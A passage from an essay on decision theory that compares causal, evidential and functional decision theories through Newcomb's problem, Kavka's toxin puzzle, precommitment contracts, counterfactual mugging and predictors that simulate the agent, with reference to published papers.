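Robert Frank, Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan tested this in an experiment published in 1993. Strangers talked in groups of three for half an hour, knowing that each would then play a single prisoner's dilemma with each of the other two. They made their choices in private and predicted what the others would do. Players cooperated about 74% of the time. Their predictions of cooperation were right about 81% of the time, and their predictions of defection about 57% of the time.

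Players expected to defect were therefore more than twice as likely to defect as the average player. But only about 76% of predictions were correct, and always predicting cooperation would have been right 74% of the time. The figures imply that players recognised about 89% of cooperators but mistook about 60% of defectors for cooperators.

These results allow a rough test of Gauthier's condition. Suppose that the cooperators were constrained maximisers, the defectors were straightforward ones, and players read each other independently. Then p is about 0.89 × 0.89 = 0.79 and q is about 0.6, so p/q is about 1.3. With r at 0.74 and the same payoffs as before, p/q would have to exceed 2.35. Constrained maximisers would do better only in a game with a smaller temptation to defect and more to gain from cooperation. If u″ were 0.9 and u′ were 0.1, for instance, the threshold would be about 1.17.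 The farmer's neighbour would not help either if he had this level of skill. If 81% of the people who seemed honest to him repaid his help, he would expect 8.1 from helping them and 9 from staying at home.

Later tests disagree about whether people can detect defectors. In 2013 Joseph Manson and colleagues had groups of three strangers make small talk without knowing that a prisoner's dilemma would follow. The participants did no better than chance at guessing each other's choices. In 2016 Adam Sparks and colleagues ran three new studies in which people knew about the game before they talked, as in the 1993 experiment. They pooled the results with those of the earlier replications and found that people could predict choices better than chance. This second arrangement is closer to the farmers' case, since the neighbour knows what he is trying to find out, but Gauthier's condition requires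 predictions that are much better than chance.

### The toxin puzzle

The farmer's help with the harvest does her neighbour some good, but in a puzzle Kavka published in 1983, the intended act doesn't benefit the other party. A wealthy scholar will put $1,000,000 in someone's bank account at midnight if he believes that at that moment she sincerely intends to drink a toxin at eight the next morning. The toxin would make her miserably ill for a day but do no lasting harm. The scholar is very good at discerning intentions, and he doesn't care whether she actually drinks it.

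If she would pay $1,000 to avoid a day's illness, her payoffs are like those of the traveller in the desert. Intending to drink and then drinking is worth $999,000, intending to drink and then refusing is worth $1,000,000, and never intending to drink is worth nothing. Forming the intention benefits her greatly, because it causes the scholar to pay her. But by eight o'clock she can check whether the money is in her account, and drinking will only make her ill, so refusing is rational on both CDT and EDT, as it was for the traveller. If she follows either theory and foresees this at midnight, she can't form the intention, so she gets no money.

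FDT's advice depends, as it did for the traveller, on how she forecasts her own behaviour. If she forms the intention at midnight by working out what she would decide in the morning, she should drink. If she could form it without thinking about the morning, FDT gives the same advice as the other two theories.

Gauthier thinks she should drink the toxin. Drinking is the only option compatible with what she intended, and it leaves her much better off than if she had never formed the intention. He notes that his opponents would accept a much worse arrangement if it were the only way to convince the scholar: someone ties her to a couch overnight, and the toxin runs into her mouth at eight. Making up her mind to drink would get her the same million without the miserable night. His opponents reply that making up her mind would be rational if she could do it, but that drinking the toxin still wouldn't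 be. Gauthier answers that it would be mad not to be the sort of person who drinks it.

Mintoff's 2002 article begins with a version of the toxin case that has much lower stakes, taken from Sobel. Someone offers a person a nickel for intending now to hand over a red pencil in five minutes, and she keeps the nickel whether or not she hands over the pencil. Most people would take the nickel and hand over the pencil, and it seems odd to call this irrational. Gauthier's theory explains why, but so does a more ordinary fact that Mintoff takes from Michael Bratman, that an intention tends to persist unless something prompts the person to reconsider it. Handing over a pencil is hardly worth reconsidering, so she does what she planned. In the toxin case, the prospect of a day of illness would make almost anyone reconsider, and the money is already hers whether or not she drinks the toxin.

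## Binding oneself before or after the prediction

Someone who expects to choose badly later can sometimes bind herself by making the bad choice impossible or attaching a penalty large enough to deter her. Suppose an agent will face Newcomb's problem on Wednesday. On Monday she can pay $10 for a contract under which she forfeits $5,000 if she takes anything except the opaque box. The predictor is right 99% of the time, both about people who sign such contracts and about people who don't. In one version of the case, he will scan her on Tuesday and then fill the opaque box or leave it empty. In the other, he did this on Sunday.

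Without the contract, a follower of CDT will take both boxes on Wednesday. If the predictor scans her on Tuesday, she can expect $11,000 if she doesn't sign and $990,000 if she does. The $979,000 difference is a causal benefit because her signature affects what he will find, and she is $978,990 better off after the $10 fee. If he scanned her on Sunday, her signature can't affect what is in the box. She loses the fee and the $1,000 she would have taken on Wednesday, or $1,010 in all.

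A self-interested follower of CDT therefore commits to cooperating only with predictors who have yet to examine her. She may still end up cooperating with one who already has, if the same contract covers both kinds. When she doesn't know which kind she will meet, she should sign such a contract as long as the chance of a Tuesday scan is above about 0.00103. But if she can add an exception for predictors who scanned her on Sunday, she should, because it saves her $1,000 whenever she meets one.

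### The dividing date

Instead of signing a contract, she could replace her whole way of deciding. A computer program could do this by writing a new program to act in its place. Arbital's *Son of CDT* describes the successor that a program following CDT would write. The parent program chooses the new code by its effects. If the predictor examined the successor after its creation, code that takes one box brings in a million dollars, so the successor will take one box. If he instead examined the parent and worked out what the successor would be like, the successor will take both boxes. The parent couldn't influence what he had already done, even if he had foreseen every line of the new code, so code that takes one box would only give up $1,000.

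If the successor later writes other programs, those programs keep the original date. A program that started over with CDT on Thursday would want its successor to take both boxes from anyone who had scanned it on Tuesday. But a predictor could foresee this on Tuesday and leave the opaque box empty, so the parent has reason on Monday to rule this out.

Whether copies cooperate also depends on when they were made. If someone copies the new program on Tuesday, the two copies will cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma. If someone had instead copied the parent on Sunday, and each copy had rewritten itself on Monday without being able to read the other's code, the two new programs would be identical. Each would still defect, because neither parent could affect what the other wrote.

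### Is it a defect to want a replacement?

The dividing date strengthens Yudkowsky and Soares's complaint that agents who follow CDT would benefit from abandoning it. On Wednesday the successor may face two predictors with the same record and the same boxes, and take one box from one and both from the other because they made their scans on different days. The successor therefore doesn't follow FDT, even though it has replaced CDT.

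Causalists reply that the date matters because only a commitment made before the scan affects what the predictor puts in the box. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, reject CDT for another reason but accept that a causalist can easily justify this change of behaviour.

DiGiovanni (2023), in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, compares the charge that CDT contradicts itself to a familiar complaint about consequentialism, the view that the right act is the one with the best consequences. A consequentialist may decide to follow strict rules because people who calculate case by case do more harm, but she still judges the rules by their consequences. Similarly, a follower of CDT who installs a new procedure on Monday does so because CDT recommends it. This seems a good answer to the charge, but the follower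 of CDT still expects only $11,000 from the Sunday predictor.

Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne go further. They discussed cases in which standard decision theory leads agents through a series of choices to disaster, and argued that this doesn't count against the theory if it happens only to agents who can't bind themselves. Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, argues that their claim has surprising implications for other debates and that we should reject it. The claim does look too generous, because it would excuse CDT whenever nobody offers the agent a contract before the scan, and agents who can't bind themselves depend most on their theory's advice.

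### When EDT pays for a contract

A follower of EDT takes only the opaque box on Wednesday whichever day the predictor scanned her, so the contract would only lose her $10. With transparent boxes, she would pay for the contract before looking, as she would for the blindfold. The table gives the most that each agent would pay on Monday for a contract to take only the larger box, whatever she sees. It assumes that the predictor modelled each agent's reasoning, which matters only for FDT.

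| | CDT | EDT | FDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opaque box, Tuesday scan | $979,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Opaque box, Sunday scan | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Transparent boxes, Tuesday scan | $979,000 | $979,000 | $0 |
| Transparent boxes, Sunday scan | $0 | $979,000 | $0 |

In the last row, the predictor has already filled the boxes, but the agent hasn't looked inside. Under EDT, her signature is good evidence that the million is there. Looking inside matters as much to her as the scan does to a follower of CDT. Oesterheld and Conitzer think it would be hypocritical of her to criticise CDT for changing its advice after the scan, since EDT changes its own advice after she looks.

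### The successor of an EDT agent

In *When does EDT seek evidence about correlations?*, Finnveden asks what successor a follower of EDT would build. He assumes that nobody can observe or predict what anyone else does, so the only connection between two agents is that they may reason alike.

In his example, Alice and Bob each build a program, and the programs then play a prisoner's dilemma in which each can pay $1 to send the other side $10. Alice can build a program that always defects, or an updateless one, which keeps using the probabilities Alice had at the start. She thinks that Bob has a 50% chance of building an updateless program and that two updateless programs would almost certainly make the same choice. Her updateless program would therefore calculate that cooperating is worth about 0.5 × $10 − $1 = $4, and would cooperate.

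Alice, however, believes that her choice of program is no evidence about what Bob builds or what his program does. She should therefore expect to receive the same amount from Bob's side whichever program she builds, and the defector saves her $1, so she builds the defector. If she had thought that her choice was strong evidence about Bob's, she would have wanted a program that sent him money. Finnveden concludes that the successor helps the agents whose choices were correlated with its parent's when the parent built it, and ignores any correlations of its own. The moment of creation is a cutoff here too, but for correlations instead of effects.

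Whom an agent should help changes if the evidence runs in only one direction. Suppose Alice's choice is evidence about Bob's, Bob's about Carol's, and Carol's about Alice's. Each can pay $1 to send $3 to either of the others, and choosing to send raises the probability of the matching choice by 0.5. If Alice sends money to Bob, that is evidence that Bob will send money to Carol, which doesn't benefit Alice. If she sends it to Carol, that is evidence that Bob will send money to her, so her expected gain is 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50. A selfish Alice should therefore help Carol, whose choice is evidence about hers. Finnveden infers that Alice would want her successor to find out whose choices were evidence about hers and help those people.

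These results hold only without prediction. Finnveden notes that if Alice and Bob could see each other's programs, building the updateless program would be much better than building the one that defects.

### Commitments that reach nobody

DiGiovanni argues that competition needn't favour agents who always take one box, as FDT recommends, even if followers of CDT turn themselves into one-boxers whenever a scan is coming. An agent benefits from being the kind of person others treat better after observing her, but it doesn't follow that she benefits from doing what *would* have improved their treatment of her if she had been able to influence it. Committing herself when the commitment affects a prediction gives her no reason to act the same way when it can't.

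A commenter replied that followers of CDT either commit themselves so broadly that they behave like followers of FDT or end up with fewer resources. DiGiovanni grants that a theory like FDT may be the simplest generalisation of the useful commitments, but he expects competition to work against it wherever the extra cooperation uses a lot of resources.

With the two predictors, which agent does better depends on whether we compare them from Monday or from Saturday. Among agents whose boxes already have the same contents on Monday, the one who makes an exception for Sunday scans ends up $1,000 richer than the one who doesn't. From Saturday, the agent without the exception can expect $990,000 from the Sunday predictor, against $11,000 for the other. DiGiovanni's reply shows that a CDT agent needn't extend her commitments backwards, but it can't show that she does better overall unless she had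 some chance to commit herself before the scan.

In ordinary life, people often can bind themselves before the prediction. DiGiovanni discusses an example from Soares, in which an interviewer picks up from a candidate's manner whether she is going to be bold. If she resolves beforehand to be bold, that resolution will cause her to walk in looking confident. If she walks in looking shy, being bold ten minutes later won't change the first impression. Another commenter pointed out that trying to cultivate a habit isn't the same as being the kind of person who has it, so a resolution may bind her much less securely than a contract.

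Binding oneself can also help someone who wants to refuse a demand. Schmied, in *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"*, imagines a near-perfect predictor who threatens to reveal an embarrassing secret unless the victim pays $100. Making a threat has a small downside for him, so he threatens only people he expects to pay. Everyone agrees that the victim should commit to refusing if she can do so before he gets involved. Once the threat arrives, a follower of CDT or EDT who would rather lose $100 than face the embarrassment will pay.

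### Extracting money from a follower of CDT

The agent in Newcomb's problem wants to bind herself on Monday but not on Wednesday, and she can explain the change by pointing to Tuesday's scan. Oesterheld and Conitzer describe a buyer who wants to prevent his own later choice even though no scan or similar event will occur before he makes it.

They start with a single choice. A seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and the buyer may take one or neither. Yesterday she put $3 in each box that she predicted he wouldn't buy. Her predictions are right 75% of the time. Whichever box he buys, there is only a 25% chance that it contains the money, so he should expect to lose 25 cents:

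0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25

On EDT, he should buy nothing. CDT uses his credences about what she has already predicted. Let p₁, p₂ and p₀ be his credences that she predicted he would buy the first box, the second box or neither. The first box is full with probability p₀ + p₂ and the second with probability p₀ + p₁. These two probabilities add up to 1 + p₀, so at least one of them is 0.5 or more. Buying that box has an expected gain of at least 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50, so on CDT he should buy a box. As soon as he has paid, he agrees with the seller that his box is probably empty. In Spencer and Wells's Frustrater, a similar case, the agent could only miss out on a better prize, whereas here he hands over his own money.

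The next version adds an earlier choice. The seller made her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday she offers to cancel the sale if the buyer pays her 20 cents, and he has no way to commit himself to refusing the boxes. He expects to buy a box on Tuesday and lose 25 cents on average, so under CDT he should pay. He is then certain to lose 20 cents, although he could have turned down both offers and lost nothing.

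Solomon (2025), in *Risk-averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated*, explains why CDT values the same purchase so differently on the two days. An agent who follows CDT uses causal probabilities only for the options she has now. She treats her own future act like any other event, and asks what else is likely to be true if it happens. On Monday, the buyer therefore evaluates his purchase much as a follower of EDT would. He pays because he foresees that he will evaluate it differently on Tuesday.

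A series of choices like this breaks the principle that nobody should make a sequence of choices that she knows in advance will leave her worse off than some alternative she can identify. Schwarz discusses this principle in connection with the philosopher Arif Ahmed in *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)*. Someone who pays to bind herself before a scan doesn't break the principle, because the payment improves her prospects. The buyer could have had what he paid for by not buying a box.

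### Can a causalist keep his money?

Trying to be unpredictable would protect the buyer only if he were completely unpredictable. If the seller is right 55% of the time, she can put $2.10 in the boxes instead of $3. He will value one of them at 5 cents or more above its price, and lose about 5.5 cents on average by buying it. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention a program that reportedly played 2.2 million rounds of rock-paper-scissors against people and won 61% more often than it lost. If the seller sees the buyer toss a coin to choose a box, she can empty both boxes. Tossing the coin then causes a loss, so he will choose a box himself, as before.

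In *More troublesome sequential choices*, Schwarz objects that the buyer shouldn't rely on the credences he had before deliberating. An option should still look best at the moment of choice. If the buyer is about to buy the first box, he should think the money is probably in the second, and vice versa. If he is about to buy nothing, he should think both boxes are probably full. Schwarz therefore thinks the buyer should stay undecided. If the seller can't foresee how this indecision will end, the buyer can expect a profit, about 50 cents if he is equally likely to end up with either box. So he has no reason to pay the 20 cents, and he does better than a follower of EDT.

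If the seller can foresee how the buyer's deliberation will end, neither indecision nor any choice is stable. Schwarz still finds it intuitive that buying nothing is better than buying a box. He also understands the view that rationality gives no advice here. On that view, it may make sense to pay 20 cents if one knows that one will stupidly buy a box on Tuesday. His intuition seems right, but his version of CDT doesn't explain it, since buying nothing fails the stability test too. EDT does, because it counts a purchase as an expected loss from the start.

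In a similar case by Jack Spencer, an agent takes $35 to avoid a room where she could have taken $40, because she expects to gamble on one of the Frustrater's boxes once she is inside. Solomon suggests in reply that a causalist could be averse to risk and give less weight to the chance of the better outcomes, for example by squaring their probabilities. If such an agent has a credence of 0.5 that the Frustrater predicted the envelope and 0.25 for each box, a box is worth $31.25 to her. She will then take the $40 envelope, so she has no reason to avoid the room.

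This doesn't work so well for the buyer. With the same squared probabilities, buying a box that is full with probability c is worth −1 + 3c² dollars to him, which is positive if c is above about 0.58. If he is sure that he won't buy anything, and the seller's mistakes fall equally on the two boxes, then c is 0.875 and each box seems to be worth about $1.30 more than its price. The boxes become more tempting as he grows more certain that he will resist. Solomon accepts a similar limit in his own case, where an agent who is confident enough that the Frustrater predicted the envelope will always prefer a box.

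Oesterheld and Conitzer consider a buyer who has several sets of credences and judges each box by the least favourable set. Each box is probably empty according to one of the sets, so he buys neither. He would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. This repair is more promising, but it gives up the expected-utility formula that defines ordinary CDT.

They also consider a version of CDT that follows whatever policy the agent would have committed herself to before her first decision. On Monday the buyer sees that turning down both offers is better than paying 20 cents, so he doesn't pay. But this change makes no difference to the single choice, so he will still buy a box on Tuesday.

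The revised theory also makes the dividing date depend on trivial events. Suppose an agent decides on Thursday whether to eat a peppermint, a predictor scans her on Friday, and she faces Newcomb's problem on Saturday. On Thursday she would have wanted to commit herself to one-boxing, so on Saturday she takes one box. If nobody had offered her a peppermint, her first decision would have come after the scan, and she would have taken both boxes.

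### Paying after a lost coin toss

In all these cases, the agent improves her own prospects by binding herself early. In counterfactual mugging, binding herself before the coin toss would also improve her prospects, but she is asked to pay when she can no longer gain anything by it. A predictor who is always right tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he gives the agent $10,000, provided he predicts that she would have paid him $100 on tails. If it lands tails, he asks her for the $100. He explains all this to her after the coin has landed tails. They will never meet again, and nobody else will know what she did.

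Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth $4,950:

0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950

A policy of refusing is worth nothing. A follower of CDT who heard about the game before the predictor examined her would pay up to $4,950 to bind herself. A follower of EDT would pay as much even after the examination, as long as she didn't know how the coin had landed. Once they know it landed tails, the causal and evidential benefits of paying the $100 are both −$100, so both agents refuse.

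Timeless and updateless reasoning both favour paying the driver in the desert, but they give different answers here. A timeless agent accepts that the coin landed tails, since her procedure's output could not have changed the toss. Paying gets her nothing, so she refuses. An updateless agent still counts the 50% chance of $10,000 that she had before the toss, so she pays. FDT also recommends paying if the predictor modelled the agent's procedure.

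A commenter on DiGiovanni's post used this case to argue that followers of CDT would commit themselves to paying. DiGiovanni answered that he had in mind someone who faces the request without having had a chance to commit. He expects competition to work against agents who pay in that position. A follower of CDT might pay if the same predictor might come back or if others were watching, because paying could then bring her later rewards.

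It is hard to say that paying serves her interest. The traveller in the desert had received a lift and the farmer her neighbour's help, but this agent has received nothing. Paying would leave her $100 worse off than if she had never adopted the policy, so by Gauthier's test she may refuse, unless the policy covers enough other bets to make up for the loss. She resembles someone who bought fire insurance on credit and whose house didn't burn down, except that the insurance buyer signed a contract that a court might enforce, while this agent never agreed to anything.

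A defender of updateless choice can point out that 1,000 payers would gain about $4,950,000 in total, while 1,000 refusers would gain nothing. This is a good reason, before the toss, to want to be a payer. Someone who cared about all 1,000 people, or who gave weight to how her own life would have gone if the coin had landed heads, would also have a reason to pay afterwards. But an agent who cares only about the life she actually has would be giving up $100 for a prize that she knows nobody won.

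## When the prediction is made by simulating the agent

A follower of CDT ignores the prediction because she knows the predictor made it before she chose. If he predicts by simulating her, she may not know whether he has made it yet. Suppose he scanned the agent on Sunday and then ran a simulation so faithful that the simulated agent seems to remember the days since, sees two boxes in front of her and believes it is Wednesday. An agent looking at the boxes then has to consider that she might be the simulation. If she is, the predictor hasn't made his prediction yet, and taking only the opaque box will cause him to put $1,000,000 in the original agent's opaque box.

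Neal (2006), in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, argues that a very accurate predictor would have to measure the agent's brain in detail and simulate it, because any part of a person's memories can affect a difficult choice. On a functionalist view, which holds that anything organised in the right way has a mind, the simulation is a second conscious being, and the agent can't know that she isn't that being. The predictor may still make mistakes, as long as they come from outside the simulation, such as from a careless assistant who sometimes fills the wrong box.

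Without this argument, Neal would find the case for taking both boxes convincing. He gives two replies to the argument that a friend who can see into the opaque box would advise taking both. The friend may not be there if the agent is in a simulation, and a friend who understood the situation would tell her to take only the opaque box. Some twenty years earlier, Neal had written a paper on the simulation idea, but the journal *Mind* rejected it. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson and a blogger called Count Iblis each reached the idea independently in 2005.

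### How much the original has to matter

Let s be the agent's credence that she is the simulation. This is a self-locating credence, a degree of belief about who or where she is in a world she may otherwise know everything about. Let w be the value she would place on a dollar for the original if she were the simulation, divided by the value she would place on a dollar for herself if she were the original.

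If she is the simulation, taking one box makes the original $1,000,000 richer, whichever boxes the original then takes. If she is the original, it loses her $1,000. Therefore:

causal benefit of one-boxing = s × w × 1,000,000 − (1 − s) × 1,000

This is positive if w is greater than (1 − s)/(1,000 × s). At s = 1/2, she should take one box if w is above 0.001. If w is 1 at the same s, the benefit is $499,500, the figure that Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) give in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* With w = 1, she should take one box for any s above 1/1,001, so a slight suspicion that she is the simulation is enough. If w is 0, she should take both boxes unless she is certain that she is the simulation, in which case she has nothing to gain either way.

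On EDT and FDT, she has reason to one-box even if she doesn't care about the original. Suppose that s is 1/2 and w is 0. If she is the original, the simulation will have chosen as she does, so one-boxing is worth $999,000 more to her than two-boxing. If she is the simulation, neither choice is worth anything to her. The expected benefit of one-boxing is therefore half of $999,000, or $499,500, on both theories, but −$500 on CDT. Cooper and colleagues explain that on CDT she influences either the prediction or her own winnings, depending on who she is, whereas an agent who follows FDT treats herself as setting both at once.

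### Whose interest is self-interest?

Calling an agent self-interested doesn't determine w, because it doesn't say whose life is hers if she might be a simulation.

She might care only about whoever is having this experience now. If that is the simulation, she will never receive the original's money, and she may cease to exist as soon as she has chosen. Then w is 0, and she takes both boxes.

She might instead care about the original person, who has the bank account and the future, even if she is only a simulation. Then w is 1, and she takes one box. Neal assumes something like this when he supposes that the simulated agent has sympathy for the real one. He adds that she could have planned to give the money to charity, in which case it doesn't matter to her who receives it.

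Or she might regard every copy as herself and want them all to do well. In Newcomb's problem, w is again 1 and the simulation has no use for money, so she takes one box, for the same expected gain of $499,500.

In the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy, each player can keep $1,000 or send the other $1,000,000. The causal benefit of cooperating depends on whether a player cares about the original or about every copy. Suppose one player is the original, the other is her copy, and neither knows which she is. The table gives the benefit for a player who assigns a credence of 1/2 to each possibility.

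| Whom she cares about | Newcomb's problem | Prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Whoever has this experience now | −$500 | −$1,000 |
| The original person | $499,500 | $499,500 |
| Every copy | $499,500 | $999,000 |

If she cares only about whoever has this experience, keeping the money makes her $1,000 richer in either room. If she cares about every copy, sending the million makes the two of them $999,000 richer in total. So in this dilemma, her uncertainty about who she is matters only if she cares solely about the original. She would then keep the $1,000 if she knew she was the original and send the million if she knew she was the copy, and since she doesn't know, she sends the million.

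An agent who cares about the original is self-interested in a natural sense, because she wants what she wanted before anyone copied her. But if she is the simulation, her choice earns money for someone else. Someone who thinks that self-interest must be concern for the person actually choosing will call this generosity.

### Games with simulated players

A simulating opponent can also give a follower of CDT a reason to cooperate. If the opponent in Critch's game between programs cooperates only when a simulation of the agent does, the agent gains 2 points for the original by cooperating if she is the simulation, and loses 1 point if she is the original. She should cooperate if 2 × s × w is greater than 1 − s, where s is her probability of being the simulation and w is the weight she gives the original's points relative to her own. At s = 1/2, w must exceed 0.5, which is far more concern for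 the original than she needed in Newcomb's problem. Christiano allowed this exception for followers of CDT.

*Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) studies a simulator who has to pay for her predictions. Alice has $100,000 that an AI from a company called Bobble could invest. If the AI is honest, Alice and Bobble split a profit of $50,000. But Bobble could instruct it to steal the whole $150,000, so Alice is likely to walk away. If Alice can pay $7,000 to simulate the AI first, there is an equilibrium in which Bobble cheats 7% of the time, and Alice simulates the AI five times in six and otherwise trusts it blindly. On average, Alice gains $16,250 and Bobble $25,000. If Bobble never cheated, Alice would stop paying for simulations, and cheating would become profitable again.

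Kovařík and colleagues point out that Newcomb's problem and the desert rescue resemble this game, except that the predictor in those problems usually follows a fixed rule. They also describe a game in which both players would prefer simulation to be expensive, because one could use it to discover the other's password. Because Bobble instructs the AI before Alice looks, it has an ordinary causal reason to be honest most of the time and doesn't have to wonder whether it is in a simulation.

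*Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (2024), by the same three researchers, considers players who have to wonder whether they are simulated themselves. Two AI agents watch a simulation of themselves playing a prisoner's dilemma and then play it for real. If the simulated agents had no screen, an agent who saw a simulation would know that she was real and would defect. The researchers therefore give the simulated agents a screen too, which shows a further simulation, and so on. At each level there is a small chance, say 1%, that the device doesn't run another simulation, so the series eventually ends.

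On average, this produces 100 pairs of agents, only one of which is real. An agent has a 1% chance of being real, however many simulations she has watched. Suppose everyone cooperates until they see a defection and defects from then on. With Critch's payoffs, defecting gains her 1 point if she is real. If she is simulated, the agents above her will see it and defect, so the real agent loses 1 point. She should cooperate if 0.99 × w is greater than 0.01, so w only has to be slightly above 0.01. The researchers assume that simulated agents care only about real payoffs, which makes w equal to 1. They show that this setup is equivalent to playing the game repeatedly without a fixed end. As in repeated games, the threat of defection can also enforce unfair terms, such as requiring one agent to accept exploitation whenever the number of simulations is divisible by 10.

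### What the credence should be

A credence of 1/2 in being the simulation seems natural if the predictor always runs exactly one simulation. Cooper and colleagues consider a less accurate predictor, who is right 75% of the time. He tosses a coin. If it lands heads, he decides at random whether to fill the opaque box. If it lands tails, he simulates the agent and acts on the result. Someone looking at the boxes might be the original agent after heads, the original agent after tails, or the simulation.

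Philosophers disagree about how to divide her credence. "Halfers" say that she would be looking at the boxes however the coin landed, so her credence in tails should stay at 1/2. They split this equally between the two agents who exist after tails, so s is 1/4. "Thirders" give each of the three possibilities the same credence, because each occurs equally often on average, so s is 1/3. The same dispute arises over Sleeping Beauty, who wakes once if a coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and doesn't remember the first waking when she wakes again.

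With $1,000,000 at stake, an agent with w = 1 takes one box on either view. If the opaque box could hold only $2,500, the dispute would matter:

halfers: 1/4 × 2,500 − 3/4 × 1,000 = −$125

thirders: 1/3 × 2,500 − 2/3 × 1,000 = about $167

Under EDT, an agent who is sure that she is the original calculates a benefit of $250 from one-boxing, so CDT agrees with EDT here if she is a thirder but not if she is a halfer. Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein proved a general result of this kind in 1997. If everyone whose choice depends on the agent's is an exact copy of her, a thirder who follows CDT can always accept the policy that was best in advance. She accepts a policy if, when she expects to follow it, she sees nothing to gain from acting differently.

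The same reasoning applies to the traveller at the cash machine, if the driver simulated her standing there. She may be the simulated traveller, and paying would then get the original a lift. If she is sure she will refuse, she should be nearly certain she is the simulation, because an accurate driver would have left the original in the desert. If she follows CDT and cares about the original, she therefore can't settle on refusing, although CDT recommended refusing when she knew she had already been rescued.

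But CDT doesn't recommend every policy it can accept. In an example from Cooper and colleagues, Dorothea plays a prisoner's dilemma with her twin Theodora. Theodora chooses twice, with no memory of the first time, and counts as cooperating only if she cooperates both times. Dorothea gets 3 if both twins cooperate, 2 if both defect, 5 if only she defects and 0 if only she cooperates. Theodora's choices depend on Dorothea's policy as if, each time she chose, she ran three simulations of Dorothea and, with probability 5/6, copied the majority.

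There are six simulations and one Dorothea, so a thirder has credence 6/7 that she is a simulation. CDT then permits three policies: never cooperating, cooperating about 36% of the time, and cooperating about 88% of the time. Evaluated in advance, these are worth about 2.08, 1.68 and 2.19 respectively. The third is the best policy available to her, and the second is the worst. Her uncertainty about who she is makes the best policy acceptable under CDT, but CDT does not require her to choose it over the other two.

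### Agents who know who they are

Aaronson hoped that someone could take the million and still believe that the future doesn't affect the past. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who rejects CDT, thinks this works only in some cases, because the simulation may not care about the original. If the predictor is about to switch the simulation off, she may not care what is in the boxes. Carlsmith says that anyone who replies that she ought to care is objecting to her preferences, and decision theorists don't usually tell agents what to want.

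Carlsmith also describes cases in which the agent knows who she is. In a twin dilemma, she could have a blue hat and her copy a red one. The copy's maker could even have changed its values, so that she wants a flourishing utopia and it wants paperclips. Carlsmith thinks she should still cooperate if their choices are closely enough correlated and mutual cooperation is valuable enough. A follower of CDT can't get this result from doubts about her identity, because she can see from her hat that she isn't the copy.

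If the predictor doesn't simulate anyone but reads faces, looks at genes or uses statistics about similar people, nobody inside the prediction could be having the agent's experience, so s is 0 and a follower of CDT takes both boxes. Neal thinks that anyone who considers Newcomb's problem a serious paradox must at least suggest how such methods could be accurate enough. That demand is reasonable if the predictor is almost never wrong, but EDT recommends one-boxing whenever the predictor's accuracy, p, is above 0.5005, and a face-reader could easily be that accurate.

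Carlsmith adds that his wish to take one box doesn't come from doubt about whether he is a simulation. He imagines practising with play money as often as he likes. The opaque box is full every time he takes it alone and empty every time he takes both, even when he changes his mind at the last moment. By the time he faces the real boxes, he feels that he knows what each choice will get him, without ever having wondered whether he is a simulation. A defender of CDT can answer that practice would teach him only how well his choices match the predictions, which she already accepts.

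These objections show that simulation doesn't turn CDT into EDT, but not that CDT gives bad advice when the agent really might be the simulation. A follower of CDT can take one box when the predictor simulates her and both when he reads her face, because her choice might influence the prediction only in the first case. CDT's advice then depends on how the predictor works as well as on his track record. MacAskill found the same dependence implausible in FDT.

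Cooper and colleagues try to extend the argument to predictors who don't simulate. They suggest that if a prediction is bound to match the agent's choice, perhaps she should treat the prediction as an exact copy of herself and give some credence to being that copy. They then describe a way to assign such credences without any simulations, which works whenever the other party's behaviour varies smoothly with the agent's policy. With these credences, an agent who follows CDT can always accept the policy that was best in advance. They also prove that if a tiny change of policy can abruptly change the other party's behaviour, then in some cases no reasonable assignment of credences makes this possible.

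Their extension has a serious drawback. To handle twins with differently coloured shoes, they allow an agent to give credence to being in situations where she would see something other than what she actually sees. An agent looking at her own red shoes might therefore have to give some credence to being the twin in blue ones. Infinitely many sets of credences would make the best policy acceptable, and she has no evidence about where she is that favours one over another. This suggests that the credences are weights chosen to make CDT agree with the best policy, not beliefs about who she is.

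### The person and the procedure

In his reply to Carlsmith, Soares questions the assumption that "you" refers to one particular body. He thinks that if two exact copies are in identical rooms, both are you until they see something different. On this view, it isn't mysterious that the same words appear on two whiteboards light-years apart, since the same agent is writing on both.

This is also a problem for an agent who cares only about whoever is having this experience now. If she and the simulation are exact duplicates, Soares would say that both of them are having the experience, so she can't use it to single out one of them to care about. But she can still care about whichever of them will leave the room with the money. Carlsmith's selfish agent needs only this distinction, which remains even if there is nothing more to say about who she is now.

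Most predictors don't contain a whole duplicate of the agent. Soares imagines one who couldn't guess what the agent would draw on a whiteboard but can easily tell whether she will take one box. This predictor has reproduced only the small part of her that makes simple decisions. Soares therefore says that his decision procedure, rather than he as a whole person, controls what was in the box, because the predictor's reasoning included that procedure.

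Soares compares this to two calculations. Someone checks whether 7 divides 1,331 and bets on the answer. Later, someone else works out whether 1,331 is prime, doing the same division as one step. It would be odd to say that the longer calculation caused the bet. For Soares, a person is like the longer calculation, and her decision procedure is like the division that both calculations include.

Carlsmith asked Soares whether he controlled the output of his own procedure, and Soares answered that the procedure controls what Carlsmith does. This explains why a follower of FDT can take one box even when s is 0, since the predictor may have run her procedure without creating a simulated person she might be. But it doesn't give the procedure interests of its own. The person still receives the million, and she must decide whether to regard what the procedure did earlier as something she did.

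Soares concedes that the distinction is less sharp for someone still undecided about Newcomb's problem. Her choice may depend on her personality and on the argument she heard last, so her procedure includes much more of her. A predictor would have to reproduce all of this to get her choice right, and is therefore more likely to create someone she could be. Someone who settled long ago on taking one box is much easier to predict, perhaps from a model too simple to have any experiences, so she has less reason to wonder whether she is inside it.
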